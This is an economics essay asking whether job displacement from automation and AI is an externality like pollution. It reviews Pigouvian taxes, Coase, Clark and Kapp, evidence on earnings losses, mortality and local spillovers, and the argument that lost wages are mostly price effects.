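# Should Firms Pay for the Jobs They Automate? Job Displacement as an Externality

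## The argument that firms should pay for the jobs they automate

Job displacement is the loss of a job because the employer no longer needs a person to do the work. Its causes include falling sales, factory closures and automation, which means using a machine or software to do a task that a worker did. Economists have argued about the harm machines do to workers since at least David Ricardo in 1821, and artificial intelligence has revived the argument. According to *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), employers in the United States announced more than a million job cuts in 2025 and named AI as a reason for roughly 55,000 of them. Over the first nine months of 2026, AI became the reason employers gave most often, for about a fifth of announced cuts. These figures are a loose guide to how many jobs software has replaced, because they record what employers announce, and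 an employer may find it more flattering to credit AI than to admit weak sales.

A firm that replaces a worker with software keeps the saving. The worker may spend months without pay and then take a worse job, while local shops lose a customer and the government loses a taxpayer and may have to pay unemployment benefit. One argument, now common in the debate over AI, treats these losses as a kind of pollution and concludes that the firm should pay for them. It runs in four steps:

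1. Automation causes large losses to workers and to the places where they live.
2. The firm that automates does not pay for those losses.
3. A firm that causes a cost without paying for it does too much of whatever causes the cost, as an untaxed polluter does. So firms automate too much.
4. Therefore the firm should have to pay.

Whether the losses are large and whether the firm escapes them are factual questions. The claim that firms automate "too much" comes from economic theory, and means that the last jobs a firm automates save it less than everyone else loses. The conclusion that firms should pay adds a judgment about what ought to happen, and is less closely tied to the theory than it looks. Someone could think that firms automate exactly as much as they should and still believe that a decent firm looks after the people it lets go, or agree that firms automate too much but prefer to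 subsidise employment.

### The mill and the laundry

The comparison rests on the theory of externalities. An externality is an effect of one party's decision on others for which the decision-maker neither pays nor is paid. The standard example, factory smoke, goes back to the Cambridge economist Arthur Cecil Pigou and *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Conversable Economist's *Pigouvian Taxes and Bounties* (2017) reprints a passage in which Pigou listed what smoke costs a large town: damage to buildings and vegetables, extra artificial light, and "expenses for washing clothes and cleaning rooms". The example of the mill and the laundry comes from this last cost.

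Suppose a mill sells cloth at £95 a bale. The first bale it makes in a week costs £10, the second £20, the third £30 and so on, because each extra bale takes more overtime and worse machines. The mill will make nine bales, since a tenth would cost £100 and lose money. But every bale also puts out smoke that costs the laundry next door £30 in rewashing, and the mill has no reason to count that. The mill earns £25 on the seventh bale, £15 on the eighth and £5 on the ninth, each less than the laundry loses, so the two businesses together would be better off if the mill stopped at six.

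Suppose the government now charges the mill £30 a bale. This is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the cost that one more unit of an activity imposes on others. The seventh bale costs the mill £70 to make plus £30 in tax, which is more than it sells for, so the mill stops at six.

| | No tax | Tax of £30 a bale |
|---|---|---|
| Bales made | 9 | 6 |
| Mill's profit after tax | £405 | £180 |
| Tax revenue | £0 | £180 |
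| Laundry's loss | £270 | £180 |
| Total (profit plus revenue minus loss) | £135 | £180 |

The total rises by £45, because the laundry saves £90 on three bales' worth of smoke while the mill gives up £45 of profit on those bales. Some smoke remains under the tax, and it should, because each of the first six bales earns the mill more than its smoke costs the laundry.

The size of the tax matters. If the government overestimates the damage and charges £60 a bale, the mill makes only three bales and the total comes to £135, the same as with no tax. Anyone who wants to apply this remedy to jobs therefore needs a rough figure for how much harm one more automated job does to people other than the firm, not just the claim that displacement does some harm.

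The mill and the laundry can also reach six bales without a tax. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) disputed the usual conclusion that the law should make the factory owner liable. If the mill has a legal right to smoke, the laundry can offer it £27 to give up the seventh bale. Both gain, because the mill would have earned £25 on that bale and the laundry would have lost £30. The laundry will not pay enough to stop the sixth bale, which earns the mill £35. If the laundry instead has a right to clean air, the mill buys permission for six bales and finds the seventh not worth the price. Output is the same either way, and the law determines only who pays whom. Economists call this the Coase theorem. It holds when the parties know their rights and can bargain at little cost, which is plausible for two neighbours but much less so for a large plant and everybody who depends on its payroll.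 The workers or their union can at least negotiate with the employer, but the shopkeeper down the road has no part in those talks.

### Charging the firm and compensating the worker

With the tax in place, the laundry still loses £180. The government collects £180 in revenue, which it can give to the laundry, spend on roads, or return to mills in general as a flat payment that does not depend on their output. The mill makes six bales in every case, because the tax on a seventh deters it from making more. The government could instead compensate the laundry for its full £270 loss out of general taxation and leave the mill untaxed, but the mill would then go on making nine bales.

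"The firm should pay" can mean a charge that changes what the firm does, or compensation that reaches the person harmed. A law that makes the mill liable to the laundry does both, but either can be done without the other. Full compensation also has a drawback, because a laundry that gets back every pound of damage has no reason to move upwind.

The debate on jobs has the same split. An automation tax (a charge on replacing workers with machines or software) could slow automation without any money going to the people who lose their jobs. Generous public benefits could fully compensate those people while firms automate as fast as before. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue for an automation tax, want policy to address the competitive pressure that pushes firms to automate, and not just what happens to workers afterwards. Someone who wants severance pay for laid-off staff is mostly concerned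 with what happens afterwards, so they have less need to show that there is too much automation. They do have to show that the worker has a claim on the firm in particular.

### Where the argument came from

The idea that employers push part of the cost of labour onto other people is about a century old. In *Studies in the Economics of Overhead Costs*, the American economist John Maurice Clark (1923) distinguished costs that rise and fall with output, like the leather in a shoe, from overhead costs, like the upkeep of a factory, which continue even when the factory is idle. A machine's upkeep is overhead, and the machine's owner pays it. Workers need upkeep too, since they have to eat and stay healthy in slack months as well as busy ones. But nobody owns a worker, and so, Clark wrote, "his maintenance is his own burden and not an obligation of industry", except so far as wages happen to cover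 it.

The wage contract thus lets an employer stop paying a constant cost by laying the worker off, but the cost continues. Clark observed that a laid-off man does not avoid it by sleeping on a park bench and living on fifteen cents a day, because his capacity to work deteriorates, and he and the community both bear the loss. Clark put the cost at $4.8 billion a year, based on an average of four million unemployed and $1,200 a year to keep each of them and their dependants. He also saw that the market would not correct this, because each employer feels the effects of what all the others do, but only part of the effects of what he does himself. The employers best placed to steady employment therefore have too little reason to try. Clark was describing an externality, though he did not use the word.

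Clark's reasoning supports charging firms for the months a displaced worker spends searching for a job better than it supports charging them for the replacement itself. His subject was idleness caused by the seasons and the business cycle, and for that he was firm that "fair social accounting would place a major part of the burden on industry". But he thought some unemployment was unavoidable in moving people to where industry needs them, and that employers and workers share its burdens and benefits. He distinguished the cases by cost. Putting an idle worker back to work in a sound trade costs society almost nothing, because the worker's time was being wasted, whereas committing a worker to one trade permanently costs about what that worker could earn in another. A clerk permanently replaced by software fits neither case well, because the clerk is idle for now but has no old job to return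 to.

K. William Kapp, an economist who taught at Columbia University while Clark was a professor there, carried the idea further in *The Social Costs of Private Enterprise* (1950). Long before AI, he counted unemployment and the effects of technical change, along with air and water pollution, among the costs that businesses shift to others. The Veblen Institute's summary of the book describes pollution, unemployment and work accidents as results of a single mechanism, in which businesses shed their responsibilities.

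Kapp also connected the argument to machines, which Clark had mostly left out. His later article, *Socio-Economic Effects of Low and High Employment* (Kapp, 1975), restated Clark's point that employers can disregard the fixed cost of labour, and added that this affects every business decision, including the choice of labour-saving machinery. A firm comparing a worker with a machine counts the machine's whole cost but only part of the worker's. The rest falls on the worker, as a lower standard of living, or on the community, as relief and welfare spending. Kapp thought this problem was built into the wage system and did not blame employers for it. He suggested that a guaranteed annual wage would remove it by making labour a fixed charge on the firm.

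Kapp, one of the argument's founders, accepted that firms shift the cost of unemployment to others but thought charging them for it was the wrong response, so he probably would not have joined today's tax campaigns. Routledge, which publishes a volume of his papers, presents him as rejecting taxation, bargaining and lawsuits as ineffective and too tied to the market. *K. William Kapp's Social Theory of Social Costs* (Berger, 2015) traces this to his belief in planning, by which society should prevent such costs in advance.

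### The comparison in the age of AI

Most people who now compare job displacement to pollution want firms to pay for it. Chan and Li, in *Why We Need an AI Tax in This Age of Job Displacement*, written for the Chinese think tank ANBOUND after the layoffs of autumn 2025, point to carbon taxes, which hold polluters accountable, and argue that the external costs of AI likewise "should not be borne solely by the unemployed". They would tax profits from AI and spend the revenue on retraining and basic support. The Sling's *A Progressive Platform for Confronting the AI Threat to Jobs* (2026) calls for taxing firms whose industries impose heavy costs on society, "whether job dislocations or pollution", and reproduces the diagram from environmental economics textbooks in which a tax raises a polluter's costs to match the harm it does. The law professor Daniel Solove, in *AI's Tax on Society* (2026),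 counts replaced workers, depleted water and scraped personal data among the costs that AI companies push onto everyone else. He doubts that politicians will pass a tax, but he wants companies to bear these costs so that it becomes clear in the market which uses of AI are worth having.

Others make the same demand for different reasons. The basic-income advocate Scott Santens takes his case from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. His *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All* (2026) would let firms share their gains through shorter hours, lower prices or payments to displaced workers, and would make firms that do not share them "pay the cost of the economic damage they cause". Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, proposes taxing AI to fund a mass employment programme in *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), published in The American Prospect. He argues partly that the tax code taxes wages but not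 AI, so a firm gets a tax break for automating a job. That complaint could be right even if displacement were not an externality.

The proposals often fit the theory less well than their rhetoric suggests. A Pigouvian tax rises with each unit of harm. An article in The Sling proposes a special levy on the profits of AI companies, which would take the same amount from a company whose software replaced a thousand clerks as from an equally profitable one whose software replaced nobody. The article concedes that there is no time to measure the external costs precisely. Its other proposal is closer to a Pigouvian tax. Large, profitable firms that credit AI for mass layoffs on an earnings call would owe the laid-off workers a year of the wages the firms save. The payment would grow with the number of people laid off and would compensate them directly, but firms could easily avoid it by not mentioning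 AI on the call.

A deeper difficulty is that Pigou's own definition, as quoted by the American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), covers harm to third parties who are "not producers of like services". It excludes the real loss a mill suffers when a cheaper mill takes its customers. Software that does a clerk's work supplies very nearly the same service as the clerk, so the definition, read literally, covers harm to the clerk's family, the shopkeeper and the taxpayer but not to the clerk. Many economists today reach a similar conclusion by setting aside price effects, meaning gains and losses passed on only through changed prices or wages. The comparison with pollution holds only to the extent that displacement causes losses beyond these price effects.

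## What a lost job costs workers, families and towns

Economists have followed laid-off workers through tax and payroll records for decades and know a good deal about what a lost job costs. Most of this research covers layoffs in general. Few studies isolate job losses caused by machines, and those on AI are recent and measure different things. Anyone who wants to charge firms for automation has to rely on the general evidence, so it matters which workers those studies followed and why they lost their jobs.

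### Lost earnings

Much of the later research is modeled on a study of Pennsylvania. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) used quarterly earnings records from 1974 to 1986 for 5% of the state's employees. Among people who had worked for one firm since at least 1974, they compared 9,568 who left between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed. The records did not include reasons for leaving, so the economists counted a departure as part of a mass layoff only if the firm's workforce had fallen more than 30% below its late-1970s peak. Workers who left such firms were unlikely to have quit or been fired for poor work.

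Six years after a mass layoff, these workers earned $1,500 a quarter less than they would have earned in their old jobs, a loss of about 25%. The gap barely narrowed after the third year. Their pay had begun to slip three years before they left, as temporary layoffs became more common. A study that compared their later earnings with their final year's pay would therefore have missed nearly half of the loss.

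Even displaced manufacturing workers who found another job in exactly the same industry earned 20% less than expected, and those who left manufacturing earned 38% less. Losses also varied with the old job. Five years after losing their jobs, former metalworkers were losing $11,200 a year, while people from finance and services were losing $2,530. AI mostly threatens office work, so the smaller figure may be the better guide to its effects, though it comes from a time when other offices were still hiring clerks.

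Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, took the method nationwide, with Social Security earnings records from 1974 to 2008. They followed men aged 50 or under who had spent at least three years with an employer of 50 or more people, and who lost the job when that employer shrank by 30% or more. Similar men who kept their jobs that year and for the next two formed the comparison group. To turn twenty years of lower pay into one figure, Davis and von Wachter added up the yearly losses and discounted them at 5% a year, so that a dollar lost in the distant future counts for less than a dollar lost now. The total averaged $77,557 in the prices of 2000, or 1.7 years of the worker's former pay. Women lost about 1.5 years' pay. Men who lost their jobs when unemployment was high fared much worse:

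| National unemployment rate in the year of the job loss | Loss in years of former pay | Loss as a share of expected earnings over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 | 9.9% |
| 5.0 to 5.9% | 1.56 | 10.9% |
| 6.0 to 6.9% | 1.58 | 10.7% |
| 7.0 to 7.9% | 2.07 | 14.4% |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | 19.8% |

The harm that a layoff does depends heavily on the state of the economy, which the firm does not control, and this complicates a tax modelled on Pigou's. A flat charge that is about right on average would be too low in a slump and too high in a boom. Workers displaced by automation in a good year enter a market with plenty of vacancies. If many firms automated at once, though, unemployment could rise, and each layoff would then do the worker more harm.

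These figures would be too high if firms mostly lay off workers who would have fallen behind anyway. In earlier work, von Wachter and two other economists checked this by comparing everyone at firms that made mass layoffs, including the people who stayed, with everyone at firms that did not, and found very similar losses. The estimate falls by about a quarter if the comparison group also includes people who quit or lost their jobs at firms that were not shrinking so fast, but Davis and von Wachter think the higher figure is closer to the truth.

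A bigger reservation is that most layoffs are very different. Davis and von Wachter estimate about 9 million American layoffs a quarter at 2011 employment levels, and they think that many, perhaps most, job losses cause little financial hardship. The large losses fall on people who had worked for several years at a sizeable firm. Those with less than three years in the job also lose something, but an employer who replaces a call-centre worker after six months has probably done far less damage than one who replaces a claims manager after fifteen years.

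### Why the losses last, and what technology has to do with it

Most laid-off workers find work again, but at lower pay. *Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020) examined people who lost their jobs in the Great Recession and traced most of their lost earnings to hourly wages, which dropped at once and recovered slowly if at all. Losing an employer that paid unusually well explained only 11% of the loss. The more likely causes are that some of their skills were useful mainly in the old job, and that they lost a good fit with their employer that may have taken years to find.

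New technology makes some workers' skills go out of date. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They measured how fast each occupation was changing by comparing the computer and software skills employers asked for in online job advertisements in 2007 and 2017, then matched this to survey data on displaced workers. People from the fastest-changing occupations lost the most earnings. Workers who changed occupation accounted for this result. Braxton and Taska take this as a sign that these workers no longer had the skills for their old work and had to settle for lower-paid jobs.

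The workers behind the 45% figure lost their jobs for all sorts of reasons, and technology added to their losses by making their next job worse. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of losses caused by firms automating jobs. Suppose a drawing office goes bankrupt, and a draughtsman who worked there finds that every other office now wants someone who can use design software. The bankrupt firm did not cause that part of his loss, and the firms that bought the software never employed him. A tax on the firm that cuts the job would charge the bankrupt office for a loss caused by other firms' use of software.

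Evidence from Sweden is closer to the case of gradual automation. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) studied workers whose occupations shrank, and found that the decline cost them no more than 2 to 5% of their total earnings between 1986 and 2013. Those who started at the bottom of their occupation's pay scale lost up to 8 to 11%. The average loss is well below the 12% that Davis and von Wachter found for American men after mass layoffs. Differences between the two countries, including their worker protections, may explain part of the gap, but the speed of change probably matters too. An occupation can shrink over decades as people retire or move on, whereas a mass layoff puts hundreds of people with the same skills out of work in the same month.

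### Health and family

In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched the Pennsylvania earnings records to Social Security records of deaths up to 2006. Among men with long, stable employment in the 1970s, they compared those who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the early and mid-1980s with similar men who did not. In the year after the layoff, the displaced men's risk of death was 50 to 100% higher than expected. Twenty years later it was still 10 to 15% higher. If the higher risk were permanent, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life.

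These percentages apply to a small risk. Between 1987 and 1993, about 5.2 in every thousand displaced men died each year, against 3.7 in every thousand of the others. Firms might also have let their sickest workers go first, which would exaggerate the effect of job loss. To test this, Sullivan and von Wachter compared whole workforces, counting the men who kept their jobs at shrinking firms along with those who left, and the results were consistent with the main estimate. They also excluded men who died in the year of the layoff, because those deaths would otherwise have looked like job losses. Deaths rose most among men whose pay fell furthest, and lower average pay could account for half to three-quarters of the long-run effect.

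The result seems to conflict with the finding that death rates across the whole population tend to fall in recessions. Sullivan and von Wachter reply that the average worker in a recession gets more free time without losing much lifetime income. The men in their study permanently lost a great deal of income and gained no free time to make up for it.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply outside Pennsylvania. The state had a severe recession in the early 1980s, and Davis and von Wachter regard the mortality figures as "a very bad case scenario". Researchers also found more deaths after layoffs in Norway and Sweden, but no increase in Finland. None of these studies is specifically about automation, although the link between deaths and lost pay suggests that a worker's health depends more on what happens after the layoff than on the employer's reason for it.

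Job loss also harms workers' families. Davis and von Wachter cite research showing that children do worse at school in the short run after a parent loses a job, and that sons earn less as adults when their fathers' earnings have fallen permanently. The economist Ann Huff Stevens also lists a higher likelihood of divorce and lower fertility among the effects. Children fit Pigou's idea of a third party better than the workers do, because they had no say in the employment contract and do not compete with the machine.

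### Other firms and the town

The best evidence on how machines affect whole places concerns industrial robots. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) divided the United States into commuting zones, which are areas where people both live and work. It estimated each zone's exposure to robots from the zone's mix of industries before robots arrived and how fast each industry later adopted them. American firms might buy robots because their industry is already in trouble, and the estimates would then attribute to robots job losses that had other causes. To avoid this, the paper used the pace of adoption in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting robots.

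Between 1993 and 2007, American industry added about one robot for every thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the share of people in work was 0.39 percentage points lower, and wages 0.77% lower, in the average commuting zone than in one with no exposure to robots. That is about six jobs lost for each robot. They also found losses in construction, retail and personal services, where people spend their wages locally, so the six include jobs in firms that never bought a robot.

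Robots also benefited the rest of the country by making goods cheaper and raising profits, in which people elsewhere had a share. Allowing for these gains, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the country lost about 3.3 jobs per robot and that wages fell by 0.42%. The national estimate depends on a model of how the zones trade with each other, so it is less certain than the local one. Still, a town that asked for compensation for all six jobs lost per robot would be counting some losses that are offset by gains in other towns.

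The zones most exposed to robots had shown no unusual trend in jobs or wages between 1970 and 1990, which makes it more likely that robots caused the later losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no comparable harm from other machinery or from investment in information technology, so a tax that treated all labour-saving equipment alike would fall partly on equipment that did no measurable harm to local jobs.

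Layoffs at one firm can also lead to job losses at others, even when automation isn't the cause. *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs* (Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg, 2017) studied large German plants that cut at least 500 jobs, apparently often because of mismanagement or a move abroad. The average layoff removed about 1,700 jobs, or 1.9% of employment in the district. The paper compared these districts with others that had a similar mix of industries. Four years later the affected districts had lost more than 3,000 jobs, about 35% of them in other firms. Those firms did not begin to shrink until a year after the layoff, which suggests that the layoff, not a general slump in the industry, caused their losses.

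A region can lose jobs without its residents losing work to the same degree. Four years after the layoff, people who had been employed in the region when it happened were only 0.8 percentage points less likely to have a job. Workers under 50 were hardly hurt, because they moved to other regions. Workers over 50 seldom moved, and their chance of having a job fell by 3.4 percentage points. A declining town may therefore lose its younger workers and be left with the older ones, whom the layoff hurt most.

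Smaller layoffs may do less harm to neighbouring firms. Using the exact addresses of German workplaces, vom Berge and Schmillen (2023) found in *Effects of mass layoffs on local employment* that local spillovers partly offset the job losses. Responding to an earlier version of that work, Gathmann and colleagues attributed the difference in results to the size of the layoffs. They had studied layoffs at the dominant employer in a district, while the other research included much smaller cuts.

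Gathmann and colleagues found the heaviest losses among firms in the same broad industry as the shrinking plant, and they suspect that such firms depend on one another for suppliers, know-how and a shared pool of workers. A plant that automates keeps producing and ordering parts, so it would probably do less damage of this kind than one that moves abroad. The lost wages would still hurt shops and cafés. The German estimate of that effect is 0.4 local service jobs lost for each job lost in an industry that sells beyond the region.

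### What AI had done to jobs by late 2026

The figures on total employment are reassuring, at least up to the spring of 2026. *The AI job apocalypse is 'unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists several that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had collected. A working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta drew on four surveys, in which more than 90% of firms reported that AI had not affected their employment over the previous three years. A Census Bureau study found modest changes, split almost equally between increases and decreases. The Yale Budget Lab, which tracks the labour market for signs of AI's influence, reported in April that its data largely reflected stability. Andreessen Horowitz has billions invested in AI and chose research that suited its case, but the studies are real and their findings are consistent.

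*Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a Stanford University study, looked at young workers instead of total employment. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Because this figure measures a gap between the two groups, AI may have destroyed fewer jobs than it suggests. The study also found growth in entry-level jobs where AI helps people do their work. Its results are compatible with Yale's because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so total employment can hold steady while their jobs disappear.

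Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, linked to the August 2026 update of the Stanford research when he wrote of difficult issues in "certain pockets of the labor market". *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026) suggests why young workers might suffer first. Furman estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of 35 did in his day, and that AI could do 95% of his own work as a junior there in the 1990s. Junior staff mostly analyse data and write on a computer, while the chair spends the day on meetings, briefings and testimony. Furman is describing one unusual office from memory, so his account offers a possible explanation for the Stanford pattern but does not confirm it.

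If firms use AI to cut hiring of young people rather than to lay off staff, much of the harm won't appear in studies of displaced workers. A graduate who never gets a first job has no previous pay to measure a loss against, and no former employer that could be charged for it.

Counts of layoffs that employers blame on AI, such as those from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, give the least reliable picture because employers choose which reason to give. In February 2026, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report, the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Those cuts were equal to nearly a tenth of the 2025 count of cuts blamed on AI, yet outsiders could not easily check whether software had taken over the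 work. The counts can also be too low, since a firm that wants to avoid bad publicity can automate quietly and leave vacancies unfilled. Employers announced about a million job cuts for all reasons in 2025, a small fraction of US layoffs, which number in the millions every quarter.

### Who ends up paying

Firms pay some of this cost. Many give severance, and American employers pay a state unemployment insurance tax that rises, up to a ceiling, when their former workers claim benefits. But unemployment benefits cover little of what workers lose, because most of the loss comes from lower pay in later jobs. Davis and von Wachter note that even Germany's long-lasting benefits replace only a modest share of lost earnings. Even a firm that paid the full cost of its former workers' benefits would leave them with most of the loss, so the premise that firms escape most of the cost holds up well.

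The costs in the table below overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the total. The studies measure earnings before tax, so part of each lost dollar would have gone to the government. Unemployment benefit shifts some of the worker's loss onto whoever funds the benefit, and a café loses sales because workers no longer have those same wages to spend there.

| Who bears the cost | What they lose | Size of the loss | Cause of the job losses studied |
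|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Earnings | 1.7 years' pay on average, and between 1.1 and 2.8 depending on unemployment (Davis and von Wachter) | Mass layoffs of any kind |
| Worker | Years of life | 1 to 1.5 years for a man who loses his job at 40, in a deep recession (Sullivan and von Wachter) | Mass layoffs of any kind |
| Family | Children's schooling, sons' later earnings, marriages | No single figure | Job loss of any kind |
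| Local businesses and their staff | Customers and jobs | 0.4 jobs in local services for each job lost in an industry that sells beyond the region (Gathmann and colleagues) | Large layoffs, often from mismanagement or moves abroad |
| The town as a whole | Jobs, in robot-using firms and others | About six jobs a robot locally, and 3.3 nationally (Acemoglu and Restrepo) | Industrial robots |
| Taxpayers | Benefit payments and lost tax revenue | Benefits replace a modest share of lost pay (Davis and von Wachter) | Job loss of any kind |
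| The firm | Severance and higher insurance contributions | Depends on the contract and on state rules, with a ceiling on the insurance tax | Layoffs of any kind |

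## Why many economists say a lost job is not like pollution

Displaced workers lose a lot, and the firm pays for little of that loss. This does not show that firms automate too much, because many of the dollars a displaced worker loses go to other people. When software or a machine makes a skill cheaper, people who buy that skill, or things made with it, pay less. Smoke that dirties people's laundry doesn't make washing cheaper for anyone. An economist can therefore accept every figure on lost earnings and still reject the comparison with pollution.

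Many economists who say a lost job is not like pollution rely on a distinction that Jacob Viner drew in a 1931 paper on why costs rise as an industry grows. Gehrke (2019) quotes the paper's examples in *Three outstanding NOeG presentations*. When an industry expands, it buys more materials, which raises their price for every firm that uses them. If cloth mills expand, for instance, wool becomes more expensive for all of them. Viner contrasted this with an industry that carries its own goods by road and expands until its traffic slows every delivery.

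A rise in the price of wool affects the other mills only through what they pay, so it is a price effect. Congested roads are a real externality because they harm other people directly, not through prices. Textbooks call these "pecuniary" and "technological" externalities, though a "technological" externality need not involve a machine. Viner thought price effects were common and found it hard to think of convincing examples of the other kind. But of these two examples, only congestion makes society as a whole poorer. The extra money that mills pay for wool goes to sheep farmers, while nobody receives the hours that drivers lose in traffic.

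Lagueux's *Learning from the debate on externalities* describes how economists stopped counting price effects as externalities. Pigou had seemed to justify government intervention wherever an industry's growth changed its costs. His critics Howard Ellis and William Fellner replied that when growth raises the pay of a worker or the price of a field, the worker or landowner earns more for supplying the same thing, and that such a "rent is not a cost in social resources". According to Lagueux, this relieved most economists. Medema (2020) dates the profession's first serious work on externalities to the 1950s. In that decade, Scitovsky's *Two Concepts of External Economies* (1954) counted an effect as external to the market only if it was direct, meaning that it did not work through prices. A standard graduate textbook, quoted in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Externalities and Public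 Goods*, still leaves out any effects "mediated by prices".

### The carpenter and the building kit

Suppose the carpenters in a town work 1,000 hours a week at $50 an hour. Then a factory starts selling ready-cut building kits, and each $40 kit saves an hour of carpentry. Customers will no longer pay more than $40 for that hour, so carpenters' pay falls to $40. At that wage, some carpenters move a total of 200 hours a week to other uses, which are worth between $40 and $50 an hour to them and $45 on average. In this simplified example, customers want 1,000 hours' worth of work whatever the price, so kits replace the 200 hours.

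| Each week | Carpenters | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 hours that carpenters still work | –$8,000 | +$8,000 | $0 |
| 200 hours that kits replace | –$1,000 | +$2,000 | +$1,000 |
| All work | –$9,000 | +$10,000 | +$1,000 |

On each hour that carpenters still work, they lose $10 and the customer gains $10. The carpenters lose worker's surplus, the part of pay above what the worker's next-best use of the time is worth, and all of it goes to the customer. On the other 200 hours, customers gain more than carpenters lose, because a $40 kit has replaced labour worth $45 elsewhere. By contrast, if smoke costs a laundry $10 in soap and rewashing, nobody gains that $10.

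Pigou's remedy raised the combined total when applied to the mill's smoke, but a charge of any size on kits would lower it. Suppose the government charges $5 a kit. Customers now pay $45 for a kit or for an hour of carpentry, and carpenters get back 100 hours of work. The carpenters gain $4,250 and the government collects $500, but customers pay $5,000 more, so the total falls by $250. A campaigner who spread the carpenters' $9,000 loss over the 200 hours of displaced work would arrive at a charge of $45 a kit, more than the price of the kit itself. Nobody would buy one, and the town would lose the $1,000 a week it gains from kits.

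### Why a painful outcome can be efficient

Economists call an outcome efficient, or Pareto efficient after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, when no change could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. The carpenters are $9,000 a week worse off, and the outcome can be efficient even if some of them lose their homes. Efficiency means only that, now that the kits exist, no tax on them could make both carpenters and customers better off.

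That result depends on two conditions. Markets must be competitive, so that no single buyer or seller can move prices and each good sells for what one more unit costs to produce. They must also be complete, meaning that people can trade everything they care about, including insurance against future misfortunes and loans against future income.

Under competition, a customer who considers only the bill still makes the right comparison. The last carpenter still working at $40 has a next-best use of the time worth about $40, so a customer who compares that carpenter's price with a kit's is also comparing what each option uses up. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, set out the general reasoning. When a price falls slightly, sellers lose as much as buyers gain on everything they continue to trade. Some people also change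 what they do, but they were already close to indifferent between the two choices, so switching makes almost no difference to their welfare.

Completeness matters because workers could then insure against losing their jobs. If every kind of insurance existed, a carpenter who feared the kits could have bought a policy years earlier and would now be collecting on it. Carpenters who chose not to buy one would have knowingly taken the risk and saved the premium.

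### Hard cases

Price effects can be inefficient even without a real externality. When a company brings out a better kettle, the old market leader may cut its prices and lay off staff. These losses are all price effects, with matching gains for people who buy kettles. But suppose the old leader charges $15 for a kettle that costs it $10 to make, and a rival makes an equally good one for $12 and sells it for $14. When a customer switches, the customer gains $1, the rival gains $2 and the old leader loses $5. The total falls by $2 because the rival's kettle costs $2 more to make. Krugman (1991), in *Increasing Returns and Economic Geography*, pointed out that price effects don't affect efficiency under perfect competition, but do when they shift demand away from a firm whose price is above the cost of one more unit. Many firms with a brand or a patent charge such prices.

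If people stopped wearing hats, hatters would lose their jobs and the value of their skills, just as if a machine had replaced them. Their loss would be a price effect, since the money would go to the makers of whatever people now preferred, and the few who still liked hats would get them cheaply. Hardly anyone thinks that people who stop wearing hats should owe a tax. Yet if a large uncompensated loss were enough to justify charging a firm that automates, it would justify charging them too. Someone who wants to charge only the firm has to find a difference between the two cases. The alternative is to accept that they are alike, as Beraja and Zorzi (2023) do in *Inefficient Automation*. Their argument for slowing automation applies to anything that displaces labour, including moving production abroad.

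When a plant closes, the diner next door may go under. Most of the diner's loss is a price effect if its customers spend their money elsewhere, its cook finds another job and a new tenant rents the premises for less. But Krugman's exception applies here too. If a $12 lunch costs $7 to serve, the diner loses $5 on each lunch it no longer sells. Another diner earns that $5 if the customer buys the same lunch across town, but nobody does if the customer has lost their wages and eats at home. So the outcome depends on whether the spending moves or disappears, which is the question behind the models of demand loss. The closure may also do some harm that doesn't work through prices. Gathmann and colleagues suspected that neighbouring German firms relied on one another's know-how, and a firm doesn't pay for the ideas its engineers pick up from a nearby plant.

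Unemployment benefits are harder to classify. A $400 cheque is not a price effect, because it comes from the law rather than the market, but the payment alone wastes nothing, since the worker gains the $400 that taxpayers lose. Once a firm's unemployment insurance tax has reached its ceiling, however, further layoffs do not raise the tax, so other people pay for the benefits. The layoff then costs the firm and the worker together less than it costs the country.

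Lost tax revenue has a similar effect. Greenwald and Stiglitz treat it as a real externality, because every household gets a share of what the government collects and nobody considers that share when deciding what to buy. They conclude that if the government already taxes one good, a small tax on its substitutes makes people better off overall. Governments tax wages, and kits are a substitute for paid work. Suppose a customer pays $50 for an hour of carpentry, of which the government takes $10 and the carpenter keeps $40, exactly what an hour at home is worth to him. With a $45 kit instead, the customer saves $5, the carpenter is no worse off and the government loses $10, so the country is $5 poorer. This gives some support to Greg Casar's complaint that the tax code favours AI over people, but less if the carpenter finds other work and pays tax on those wages.

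The harm to health after a layoff is partly a price effect and partly a cost outside prices. Lower pay may explain much of the rise in deaths that Sullivan and von Wachter found among displaced men. An economist who applies the distinction strictly would count that part as a consequence of a price effect, because the money went to other people, whose health may have improved slightly. That conclusion is uncomfortable, because a man who can no longer afford his medicine loses far more from a missing dollar than a prosperous customer gains from an extra one. Medical bills that fall on the public are a cost outside prices. So is the shock of the dismissal itself, unless the worker's wage included extra pay for that risk.

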